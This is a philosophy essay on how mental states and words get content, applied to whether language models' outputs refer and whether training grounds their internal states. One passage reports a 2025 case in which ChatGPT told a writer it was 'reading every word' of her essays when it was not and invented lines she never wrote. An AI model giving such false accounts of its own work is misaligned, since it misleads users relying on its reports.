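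On Searle's account of unconscious beliefs, a sleeping man's neurons have content because they can cause a conscious thought. But a drug might make people think consciously about water, and the drug would not be about water. Searle also has to explain why this ability gives content to the neurons and not to the drug.

### What an experience is like

Phenomenal character is what it is like to have an experience, such as seeing red or feeling cold. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022) report in *Consciousness and Intentionality* that philosophers have widely assumed in recent decades that consciousness and intentionality are independent. Proponents of the phenomenal intentionality theory deny this. According to PhilPapers' *Phenomenal intentionality*, they hold that all original intentionality comes from phenomenal character. This reverses a more familiar approach, which tries to explain consciousness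 in terms of representation.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended the theory in "The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality" (2002). An exact copy of the woman's brain, kept alive in a vat and stimulated just as her senses stimulate her own brain, would presumably share her experience of seeming to see a large, dark animal by a fence. Horgan and Tienson argue that the copy's experience would present things in the same way as hers, even though the copy had never encountered an animal or a fence. If so, phenomenal character is enough to determine one kind of content. They can still accept that reference to a particular cow requires a connection with that cow.

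On this theory, the disjunction problem seems easy to solve. If the woman's experience presents a horse, then it does not present "a horse or a cow at night", whatever causes it. It also does not present a pattern on her retina, since she is aware of an animal, not a pattern. Swampman is no problem either, because if he is conscious, his experiences have content from the start. Woodward, another critic of causal and functional theories, argues that they have difficulty with particular cases because causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another. A causal theorist can fairly ask how a felt quality could do so.

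It is also unclear whether the woman's experience presents a *horse* or just shapes, colours and movements. If it presents only the latter, the error was in her judgement, and the theory requires that there be something it is like to judge that an animal is a horse. Supporters point to sentences such as "The chicken is ready to eat", which a listener can hear first as about dinner and then as about a hungry bird. The sounds stay the same, but the experience of understanding them seems to change. Sceptics reply that only the images accompanying the thought change.

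Supporters also disagree about how unconscious states get their content. Horgan, Tienson and George Graham derive the content of many unconscious beliefs from their functional connections with conscious states. Uriah Kriegel says an unconscious state has the content an ideal interpreter would assign to it. The interpreter's own conscious thoughts have content without being interpreted, so there is no endless series of interpreters. Angela Mendelovici defends the strongest version of the view, that all intentionality is phenomenal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* says relatively few philosophers hold that version.

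### Being wrong about every colour

In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) also argues against the rival theories without assuming her own. She starts with a distinction from statistics. A test is reliable if it gives much the same result each time, and valid if it measures the right thing. An admissions test could give students consistent scores but measure how long they had prepared rather than how well they would do at college. Similarly, a mental state might respond to the world consistently and be false every time.

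Colour may be an actual case. According to physics, a tomato's surface reflects some wavelengths of light more than others, and some philosophers think that nothing in this description matches the redness we see. If they are right, nothing is red, and everyone who sees a tomato as red is wrong about its colour, even in daylight and with healthy eyes. The mistake would still be useful, because a driver can find her car by looking for something red if it looks red to her every time. Mendelovici argues in the paper that a theory of content should allow for the possibility that objects lack colours, but she does not try to prove that they do.

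The rival theories have trouble counting colour experience as always false because they explain the woman's mistake at the fence by something unusual about it, such as the poor light or the absence of cows at night from the history of her horse-state. Nothing like this is wrong when someone sees a tomato in daylight. If the experience helped our ancestors because it occurred when they saw surfaces of a certain kind, teleosemantics implies that it represents those surfaces and is usually true. The theory could count the experience as always false if our ancestors had lived among truly coloured things that later lost their colour. But selection would eventually give the experience a new content that fitted the colourless surfaces, so the error would disappear.

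Fodor's theory has a different difficulty. For the experience to mean *red*, the surfaces of tomatoes must cause it only because redness does. If nothing is red, redness never causes anything, yet the surfaces still produce the experience. Fodor could say that a law connects redness with the experience even though nothing has ever been red. But it seems unlikely that the surfaces' regular effect on us depends on a law that has never operated.

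Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that teleosemantics can handle most cases of reliable misrepresentation and that excluding the rest is no objection to it. If a state represents whatever explains its selection, that thing must have existed, or it could not have explained the selection. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, answers that an unacceptable consequence is still unacceptable when it follows directly from the theory. She compares teleosemantics to a theory on which a person imagines something if and only if it is true. That theory implies that we can predict the future by imagining it, and its defenders could not excuse this by pointing out that it follows from the theory. In her view, teleosemantics likewise makes it too easy to establish that colours exist, because we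 could do so by studying our experiences and their usefulness without finding out what tomatoes are like.

Teleosemanticists have a better reply than the one Mendelovici rejects. Their theory implies that colour experience is about something real, such as a way of reflecting light, and nobody doubts that surfaces reflect light. Whether that property is redness depends on whether experience presents redness as something more, and the two sides disagree about that. Mendelovici's example of heaviness is harder to answer, because the evidence of how people represent weight would include their reasoning about what to expect when lifting things on the moon, not only introspection. A teleosemanticist could still say that the sensation is accurate and that people draw the wrong inference from it.

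### Unconscious beliefs and distant objects

One difficulty for the phenomenal theory, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that there may not be enough conscious states to account for all the content our mental states have. A person believes that horses have four legs even while she is thinking about lunch. If her belief gets its content from functional connections with conscious thoughts, some fact about those connections must make it a belief about horses rather than about horses and cows seen at night. A philosopher who thinks functional facts always leave such questions open cannot easily rely on them here.

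Abstract thoughts raise a similar problem. Descartes noticed that his mental image of a figure with a thousand sides was no different from his image of one with ten thousand, though he understood how the figures differed. The theory therefore needs experiences of thinking that are much more specific than mental images. People who think about quarks or democracy may not all have such experiences.

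The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case that separates experience from understanding. Someone asks a woman for the sum of 5 and 7, and she says "12", but she consciously experienced hearing a question about 10 and 14. If experience determines what she understood, she misunderstood the question and gave the wrong answer for the sum she had in mind. If the processing that produced her answer determines it, she understood correctly and the experience made no difference to her understanding.

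Even if an experience has content of its own, the theory must still explain how the experience can be about an object outside the mind. Bourget and Mendelovici's *Is Intentionality a Relation?* distinguishes three views. On the first, intentionality is a relation to ordinary objects and facts, which makes thoughts about nonexistent things hard to explain. On the second, it is a relation to abstract contents. On the third, content is an aspect of the mental state, not a separate thing the state is related to. The third view allows a person to hallucinate a horse when there is no horse. But an aspect of an experience is not itself a cow, and a woman who sees a cow by a fence could have had the same experience with a different cow there, so the view must still explain what makes her experience about this cow.

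One proposal treats an experience's content as a description that picks out whatever fits it. But no horse was by the fence, so "the horse by the fence" would pick out nothing, even though she was wrong about a real cow. The Brains Blog's *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) similarly separates being directed at something false from being about something that does not exist. The description could instead be "the thing causing this experience", which does pick out the cow, but then causation helps determine what her thought is about. A theory that takes content from experience and the target from causes would preserve the gap between them that Cummins thought error requires, but consciousness would be only part of the explanation.

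### What the theory implies about AI

If the phenomenal theory is right, a language model without consciousness has only derived content. Its false statements would be false because of how people read them, as with an outdated road sign. Researchers could still find activations that correlate with horses and help the model perform its tasks, but these activations would not misrepresent horses independently of how people interpret them.

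In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) also argues that language models have only derived intentionality, though he takes no position on what original intentionality consists in. He compares a model with a thermometer, which malfunctions when it shows the wrong temperature but does not make a mistake. He says that training rewards a model for predicting tokens, not for grasping meaning, and that randomly sampling from probable tokens does not commit the model to anything. He concludes that models cannot be morally responsible for what they produce.

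Keshet's argument from training is incomplete. Natural selection also favors understanding only for its effects on reproduction, yet it produced people who understand things. To rule out original content in a language model, Keshet would need to refute the theories on which training can supply it, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet key conditions of several of these theories. His point about random sampling is stronger, because unpredictability is not evidence of commitment.

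On the phenomenal theory, a conscious model's states might have content, but consciousness alone would not guarantee it. Suppose a model felt effort whenever it wrote a long answer. That feeling would not make its word "horse" about horses. For that, the model would need an experience that presented horses, or a state with the right connection to such an experience.

If meaning depends on consciousness, it would also be hard to find out whether an AI system means anything by what it says. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons gradually replacing a person's neurons with chips that do the same job. She would go on talking exactly as before. But if the chips lacked the brain's power to produce consciousness, Searle would have to say that at some point she stopped meaning anything by her words, even though no conversation with her could reveal when.

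### Desires, feelings and moral status

A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. On desire-based accounts, we can harm a being by frustrating its desires. On accounts based on feeling, a being has moral status only if it can have experiences that are good or bad for it, such as pleasure and pain.

A desire is always a desire for something, so a system with no content of its own has no desires. If someone stops an AI agent halfway through booking a flight, the user may not get what he wanted, but there is nothing the agent wanted. Desire-based accounts then give it no moral status. (Whether an agent with desires must also care about them, as Haugeland thought, is a further question.)

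The answer changes if teleosemantics or interpretationism is right and the agent can have goals of its own without being conscious. On some desire-based accounts, the interruption would then be bad for it. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in "AI Wellbeing" (2025) that some existing language agents may have well-being, and they doubt that consciousness is necessary for it. Other philosophers count only the desires of conscious beings, or only desires whose frustration the being can feel. On the view that requires feeling, the unconscious agent would have no moral status.

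If original content requires consciousness, no agent can have desires without being conscious. Someone who thinks unfelt desires can matter morally therefore has to decide whether Searle and the phenomenal theorists are right about content. Someone who thinks only feelings matter needs to know instead whether the system is conscious and whether any of its experiences are pleasant or unpleasant. Keshet's conclusion about responsibility does not directly settle either question, because a newborn baby's pain matters morally even though she is not responsible for anything.

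## Whether a language model's words refer to things

Whether a language model's output has meaning is a separate question from whether its internal states do. When an electronic board at a railway station shows that the 9.15 is running late, the words are about a particular train and are false if it is on time, although nobody thinks the board has beliefs about trains. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, distinguishes theories of how mental states get their content, like most of those in the previous sections, from theories of how words get theirs. He argues that a model's words could be meaningful even if the model has no states with mental content.

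The board's words get their meaning from the engineers who wrote a program to turn data about trains into sentences, but a language model's words cannot get theirs in quite the same way. Stone and Stojnić (2026) point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a model's engineers do not decide what each output should say or which words it should use. If the word "horse" in a model's output refers to horses, something else must connect the two.

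### The dictionary, the octopus and the ant

In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of symbols she looks up leads only to more strings, and she never learns what any of them is about. If she already spoke another language, she might work some of it out, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. But if she were learning Chinese as her first language, she would have nothing to start from. Harnad concluded that some symbols must be connected to the world through the senses. His example resembles Searle's Chinese room, but Grindrod notes that Searle was asking what it takes to understand symbols, while Harnad was asking what it takes for them to have meaning.

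Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar worry about language models in 2020. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, retell Bender and Koller's story of a hyper-intelligent octopus that listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict what they will write, and eventually takes the place of one of them. The octopus can keep up small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it doesn't know what to tell her. Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks or sounds. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains, they define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

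The bear is now the least convincing part of the octopus story. A current model has learned from vastly more text than two people's messages, including text about sticks and bears, and could give her sensible advice. But the conclusion about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus failing. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice is useful only because she knows what the words are about. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers who took part thought that a model could gain some real understanding of language from text alone.

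In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam imagines an ant crawling across sand and leaving a line that happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and did not set out to draw him, so Putnam denies that the line depicts him. The same would be true if the line had the shape of an English sentence. Unlike the ant's trail, a language model's output resembles English because the model learned from English text that people wrote. The example shows that shape alone is not enough for meaning, but it leaves open whether the model's connection with English speakers is enough.

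### Referring through other people

Putnam himself thought that people can refer to things they cannot identify. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), he admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the difference. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Parents name a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the end of the chain can refer to the person who was named even if most of what she believes about him is false. On both accounts, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, a view philosophers call externalism.

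Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply externalism to language models in "Do Language Models' Words Refer?" (2024). Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in "The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless", adapt one of that paper's examples. Lucy first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when she reads on an unreliable webpage that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved this result, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano. She has never met Peano, could not identify him, and has only one belief about him, which is wrong. If she can still refer to him, a model's inability to identify him is no reason to deny that its word "Peano" refers to him.

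Mandelkern and Linzen say that models are trained on "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", not on bare form. This also suggests a reply to Harnad. The reader of the Chinese dictionary cannot tell what the symbols are about, but they are about something, because Chinese speakers have used them for centuries. Harnad's example may show only that she cannot learn what the words mean, not that the words she copies out mean nothing.

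Unlike Lucy, who has met plenty of people and knows what a mathematician is, a model trained on text has borrowed every word it uses. Grindrod addresses this difference using Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who can recognise the named person and add new information about him, from its consumers, who rely on information already in circulation. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". A practice needs producers to get started, but a consumer still uses the name in the full sense. On Grindrod's view, a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. As evidence that models have absorbed the relevant information, he cites studies in which models with only pre-training sorted names into people, places and organisations fairly well.

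### Whether borrowing a name requires an intention

On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she does not refer to the emperor when she calls the animal. Evans also required an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, though Grindrod drops this requirement. If Kripke was right, a model must have at least one kind of mental state before its words refer to anything, because a community's history is not enough on its own.

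Hattiangadi and Schoubye make intentions central to their argument:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models are meaningless.

The argument for the first premise uses the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window", which can be about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat in the window for the animal and says the sentence. Everyone around her can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

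The same sounds or marks could belong to many possible languages, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to words that are not ambiguous. A speaker must somehow pick out one set of conventions. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but only footwear in Canada. They think she can do this without reflection, as long as she has a concept corresponding to each word and a thought containing that concept explains why she said the word. This condition makes the first premise more plausible, since even small children meet it, but it makes the second premise harder to defend, since something inside a model might meet it too.

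They deny this partly because the token "bat" enters the network as the same list of numbers whether it means the animal or the cricket bat. The input is the same, but the network's later layers combine information from each token with information from those around it. Stone and Stojnić use the example of "racket", which can mean a noise or something to play tennis with. Training pushes the activations for some occurrences towards predicting words like "serve", and for others towards words like "din". They cite studies from 2019 and 2021 as evidence that models distinguish word senses in this way.

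Hattiangadi and Schoubye also object that tokens are often fragments of words, so the model loses information about which units have meaning. Human listeners have a similar problem, since speech reaches them as a continuous stream. "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it". For Stone and Stojnić, the important question is whether later processing recovers the words.

A further reason concerns how a speaker gets from a question to an answer. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University, she understands the names, recalls which train to take and says so. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model has no memories of either place, only information about which tokens tend to occur together. This is a claim about what the model's internal states represent, and there is at least some reason to question it, because probes have read locations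 from Llama 2's activations.

### Which bat the community means

Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate an appeal to Kripke's condition that a speaker must intend to preserve a name's reference. They reply that this intention must be very slight, since many people could not say that they had it, and that a general intention to be part of a linguistic community is enough. They admit they have no clear argument that models have such an intention, but they see no clear argument that models lack it.

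Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention is not enough, because the community uses "bat" for both things and belonging to it does not settle which one a speaker means. They accept that people sometimes defer completely. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, and the original speaker's intention fixes what she has reported. But Sita has one speaker to defer to, while a model's training text contains millions of uses of "bat" by people who meant different things.

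They make a similar objection to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who propose that a name used by an AI system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received with that name. Suppose most of the training text containing the name "Muhammad" came from reports about a famous boxer. On their proposal, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. This would be absurd, but it follows only if the model treats every occurrence of the name alike. If the model uses context to process the name differently for different Muhammads, the main source may be different in each case.

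A different proposal is that a language model's output has meaning because it comes from meaningful text. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute this comparison to Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald and to Pepp. Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) starts from Keith Donnellan's and Kripke's criticisms of the idea that names refer by description. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy is meaningful only because the machine preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a model produces new sentences.

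They add that the model is not sensitive to meaning at all. If a community's language had the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but very different meanings, a model trained on its texts would end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English. Externalists already accept that the weights alone do not determine what the words mean, just as Putnam denied that his own idea of an elm determined what "elm" referred to. An externalist can say that each model's words have the meanings of the community that wrote its training text.

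Philosophers who agree that a language model's outputs have meaning disagree about its source. Steffen Koch argues in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025) that chains of communication connect the names a model uses to the people its training text was about. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that the outputs belong to such chains and derives their meaning from the programmers, who designed the model to give true and relevant answers. But the programmers' intention is even more general than an intention to belong to a community, because wanting true sentences does not determine which kind of bat a sentence is about.

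### Words without intentions

Grindrod also applies Ruth Millikan's theory that words survive, much as a beaver's tail splash does, because hearers respond to them in ways that benefit both speaker and hearer. What a word means on a given occasion depends on this history and doesn't require the speaker to have any particular thought. The ant's trail means nothing because the history of English does not explain its shape. A language model writes "bat" because its training picked up the factors that led people to write "bat", including what they used the word for.

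Grindrod contrasts this with a program that chooses each word based only on the one before it, which he thinks captures too little about why people use words as they do. The difference seems to be one of degree. Even the simple program puts "bat" after "cricket" because people have talked about cricket bats, so it is unclear how much of a word's history must influence a system before the system's own uses of the word count as referring to something.

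Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise of the argument from intentions for human speakers as well as for models. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may accidentally say "rats" instead. Her sentence is false, not meaningless, even though she did not intend to use the word "rats". On their view, a person produces a particular word when the unconscious process that prepares speech selects it from her mental store of words, and the word then has its ordinary meaning. A word's identity depends on a chain of earlier uses that goes back to whoever coined it. The "racket" used in tennis and the "racket" that means noise are therefore different words, since the first has roots in Arabic and the second began in Middle English as an imitation of noise.

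This also explains Sita's mistake about the bat. She was thinking of an animal, so the process selected the word for the animal, and her sentence was false. Both accounts give the right result, so the example does not show that intentions are necessary.

A variation on it does separate them. Suppose Sita sees a tennis racket in the window and means to say so, but says "bat" by mistake. She has apparently said something false about a piece of sports equipment. But her concept of a racket led her to speak, and if that concept fixes what she said, her sentence was true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that Sita was still trying to tell someone something in English, and that words have their ordinary meanings only as part of such an attempt. This is reasonable, but it relies on a general intention, which doesn't determine which kind of bat the word refers to, and they rejected Mandelkern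 and Linzen's general intention for that reason.

Suppose a user tells a language model that something was flapping around the attic last night and that a dark shape is now caught in the window. The model answers, "A bat is stuck in the window." The shape is a cricket bat. The table shows what each side would say about the model's sentence, with Sita's original remark and an ant's trail for comparison.

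| Source of the sentence | Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Stone and Stojnić |
|---|---|---|
| Sita, who thinks the animal is there | False, because she intended the animal | False, because she selected the word for the animal |
| The language model | Meaningless, so neither true nor false | False, if its processing selected the word for the animal |
| An ant's trail in the sand | Meaningless | Meaningless, because nothing selected a word |

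To find out whether the model selected the word for the animal, a researcher could compare its activations with those for sentences about caves and about cricket. She would also need to check that the difference affects what the model writes next, such as whether it advises the user to put on gloves or to pull the handle. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would object that activations, like marks on paper, can be interpreted in endless ways. But Stone and Stojnić need only show that this pattern of processing goes back to people's uses of one word and not the other, which does not require interpreting the activations.

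Pronouns are harder for the view that a model's words inherit their reference, because a pronoun has no fixed reference to inherit. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares what happened to him on two occasions. Stone and Stojnić argue that the way the clauses are connected determines what the pronoun refers to, by rules of language that hold whatever the speaker intends. Their evidence is a sentence in which Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan "and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Readers take "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although Thatcher would make better sense. But even if they are right, something has to determine how the clauses in the sentence about Liz are connected. The obvious answer for a human speaker is what she was trying to say. A model would presumably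 need some further fact about its processing to play this role, and evidence that models distinguish word senses does not establish that such a fact exists.

### False sentences without misrepresentation

If Stone and Stojnić are right, a model's sentence can be false without anything in the model having misrepresented the world. They imagine a program that finds passages in a collection of text and stitches them together by simple paraphrasing. If it found the webpage that Lucy read, it might print "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". On their view, this is a false English sentence about Peano. But the program only copied and rearranged words, and the mistake was the webpage author's. A language model might produce the same sentence because one of its states represents Peano wrongly, or because a state accurately represents what webpages tend to say about him, and the sentence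 alone does not show which explanation is correct.

Grindrod thinks that models' words are meaningful, but that pre-training does not give their internal states the functions that teleosemantics requires for mental content. Freire and colleagues similarly say that his conclusion about words, even if correct, does not justify attributing mental properties to models.

Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose some of her essays. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word." It had not read them, and it attributed lines to her that she never wrote. Stone and Stojnić argue that criticizing the answer as false makes sense only if its words have their ordinary meaning, but they do not claim that ChatGPT meant or asserted anything by them.

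If the outputs are meaningless, the answer to Guinzburg was not strictly false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text and interpret it accordingly. They allow that people can gain knowledge this way, and a user could still check the answer under its natural interpretation and find it wrong. On their view, however, the output could not be testimony. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, suggests that part of this dispute is about which framework to adopt. Whether the outputs represent the world depends on whether one thinks representation requires only that people take them up and use them, or something more, such as intentions or a suitable function.

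Even if a model's output is meaningless, its internal states could still represent things, since a rat's place cells can represent a maze although the rat has no words. But the argument that the output is meaningless depends on what those states represent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a speaker has an intention when a thought about the animal explains why they say "bat". If training can give a model a state about the animal that leads it to write "bat", their second premise is in doubt.

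## What training makes a model's internal states represent

Shea holds that learning from feedback is one process that can give an internal state a function. If he is right, and if adjusting a model's weights is learning of this kind, then training can give a language model's states functions and so make it possible for them to misrepresent. But different kinds of training reward different things, so a given state's function is not obvious.

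In an example adapted from Williams, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and few people hear about it. Almost everyone who writes about Poland still calls Warsaw the capital, and so does everyone who rates a language model's answers. After training on their texts and ratings, the model answers "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital. The table shows how this answer and two alternatives rate by three standards.

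| Standard | "Warsaw" | "Kraków" | "Gdańsk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Success | Usually failure | Failure |
| Approval of uninformed raters | Success | Failure | Failure |
| The facts | Failure | Success | Failure |

Suppose a model is trained on text by people who mistakenly believe that Kraków is Poland's capital, and researchers find an activation pattern that links Poland with Kraków and leads the model to give that answer. The pattern misrepresents Poland if its function is to track which city is the capital, but it is accurate if its function is to track what those people write or believe.

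### The vector grounding problem

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that training can connect a model's states to the world. The paper adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to language models, which calculate with vectors instead of symbols, and asks whether those vectors can be about things independently of anyone's interpretation. It does not claim that models have minds or understand language, since neurons that detect edges can represent edges without understanding them.

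They distinguish five things that people mean by "grounding":

- Referential grounding connects a representation with what it is about, such as the word "Warsaw" with the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it with representations from the senses and from movement, such as a memory of Warsaw's streets.
- Relational grounding connects it with other words, such as "Poland" and "capital".
- Communicative grounding is the work people do in conversation to agree on an interpretation, for instance that they mean the Polish city and not Warsaw, Indiana.
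- Epistemic grounding connects it with stored information, such as an entry in a database of capitals.

In the Warsaw case, the model could have all of the last four kinds of grounding. It might associate "Warsaw" with the right photographs and the right words, agree with the user about which Warsaw they meant, and find it in a database that nobody had updated. Its answer would still be false because of where the Polish government is. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations only with other representations. They allow a possible exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their role in inference.

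Harnad's solution was to connect symbols with the senses. In the first version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière examined this idea with a thought experiment about a "sensorigraph", which supplies a data set of human sensory experience. The data contain far more information about how people interact with the world than text does, so a model trained on them might speak much more coherently than a language model. But the difference is one of degree, because text carries some of this information too.

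Giving a model more information does not by itself create a standard of error. Suppose a model is trained only to predict the next moment of recordings made by tourists in Warsaw, who walk past old signs welcoming them to the capital. If the model predicts the signs correctly, it has done everything its training required. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a similar doubt about CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Matching an image with its caption counts as success in that training even if the caption is false.

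The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The first condition is easier to meet, because a model can get information about enriched uranium from other people's words, as most people do. Williams sees a difficulty even with this condition, because people often write about things that are absent, past or imaginary, which makes the word "coconut" a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

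### What prediction selects for

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, challenges the claim that models meet the second condition. It concludes that a pre-trained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together), and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs.

The Warsaw case shows why pre-training might not favour the facts. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Suppose that, of every 100 sentences that name Poland's capital, 95 say "Warsaw" and 5 say "Kraków". A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 95% and 5% has an average penalty of

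−(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits.

If a model instead gives Kraków 95% and Warsaw 5%, its average penalty is about 4.11 bits. Training would make this second model resemble the first, even though the second was right about Poland.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's proximate function is to predict the next token. They argue, more tentatively than they do for fine-tuning, that a model can also acquire ultimate functions, things it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. Their main reason is efficiency. Suppose there are 200 countries and 50 common ways of saying what a country's capital is. A model could store all 10,000 sentences, or just 200 pairs of countries and capitals and 50 sentence patterns. The second method takes much less storage and works for sentences that were not in the training text. Training therefore pushes a model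 to track the facts that the text describes.

But a list of what people believe the capitals to be would save just as much room as a list of the actual capitals, and when people are wrong, it would predict their sentences better. If a thousand writers had each gone to see where the Polish parliament met, its location would best explain their agreement, even if a few made careless mistakes, but if they had all relied on the same old encyclopaedia, the encyclopaedia would best explain it. The argument from efficiency is a reason to doubt that pre-trained states represent *only* co-occurrence statistics, but it does not show that they represent the facts.

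Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, the network that learned to continue games of Othello. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that marked a square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they edited the activations to change a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. So the network uses these states, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that their function is to carry information about the board.

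An accurate list of moves determines where every piece is, so the text always matched the board in this training. Suppose that in a later game a player opens on d3 but the record-keeper writes c4, which is also a legal opening move. The network's state will match the record and not the board. Because the two never differed in training, the training provides no reason to call the state wrong about the board rather than right about the record. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect pre-training to produce states about the world only in limited areas, since most text does not follow rules as strict as those of a board game.

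Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire functions while it is answering a prompt. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, language models saw examples of colour words paired with numerical codes for the colours, then had to supply codes for other words. Success depended on what the colours were. If a model works out the task from the examples and produces activations that suit the task, Coelho Mollo and Millière think those activations may have been selected for a task about the world. This stretches the idea of selection, because the model's behaviour has not yet had results that could explain why the behaviour persists.

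### What raters select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more directly from fine-tuning. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the chosen answers more probable. States that help the model answer accurately persist for that reason, so, they argue, these states have the function of tracking the relevant facts. A model that sometimes hallucinates can still have such states, because grounding requires a standard of accuracy but doesn't require the model to always meet it.

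In the Warsaw case, the judges follow their instructions and sincerely choose the false answer. The algorithm receives only their choices, which depend on what they believe. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the strong general claim that models can access truths about the world only through the people who supply text and feedback, who can easily distort them.

If fine-tuned states represent human beliefs, as the ICML paper concludes, the state behind the answer "Warsaw" is accurate. The model could still make mistakes, since a state that led it to answer "Gdańsk" would match neither the facts nor what people believe. It could also be very useful, because many human beliefs are true. The ICML paper argues that, at least for understanding, a system can have abilities that matter in the world without having states directed at it.

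The facts affect the reward only through the judge's beliefs, but it does not follow that the model's states must represent those beliefs. A horse affects a woman's brain only through her retina, and this does not mean that she can think only about her retina. The model's case is different, though, because a false answer that the judge approves earns the same reward as a true one and does just as much to explain why the state behind it persisted. A vervet monkey's false eagle calls, by contrast, do not help to explain why the species has that call.

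Suppose the judges assess answers to 1,000 questions and have true beliefs about 950 of the answers. A model that always told the truth would win their approval 950 times, while one that always said what they believed would win it 1,000 times. On the other 50 questions, training favours the false answer. A real model may be unable to distinguish those 50 questions from the rest. In that case, its internal states respond in the same way to the truth and to what the judges believe, and its training history does not clearly favour either as what those states represent.

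Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges are part of a larger arrangement. A company hires them to reward accurate answers, may check their work against other sources, and might replace them if it discovered the mistake about Poland. If the company keeps the arrangement because it makes answers more accurate, then truth helps explain which states persist, and the judges' approval is a means to accuracy. This reply is good when somebody checks the judges' work, but when nobody does, the main connection between the reward and the truth is the company's intention.

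Relying on that intention may seem to make the model's content derived. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state can owe its meaning to other people's thoughts and still mean something without anyone interpreting it now, as a person's thoughts about uranium do. A reader of their 2026 blog post objected that engineers also tune an ordinary controller until its states guide successful behaviour, and that in both cases a human judges what counts as success. A teleosemanticist could accept the comparison and credit the controller with very simple content, but would then have to count another everyday device among the things that represent.

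If the government left Warsaw only after training had ended, the judges were right about Poland throughout training, so the truth of "Warsaw" and the judges' belief in it explain equally well why the state persisted. The model's answer is now out of date, but whether the state is wrong depends on which explanation fixes its content. The frog poses the same problem, because the small, dark moving things its detector responded to were also food.

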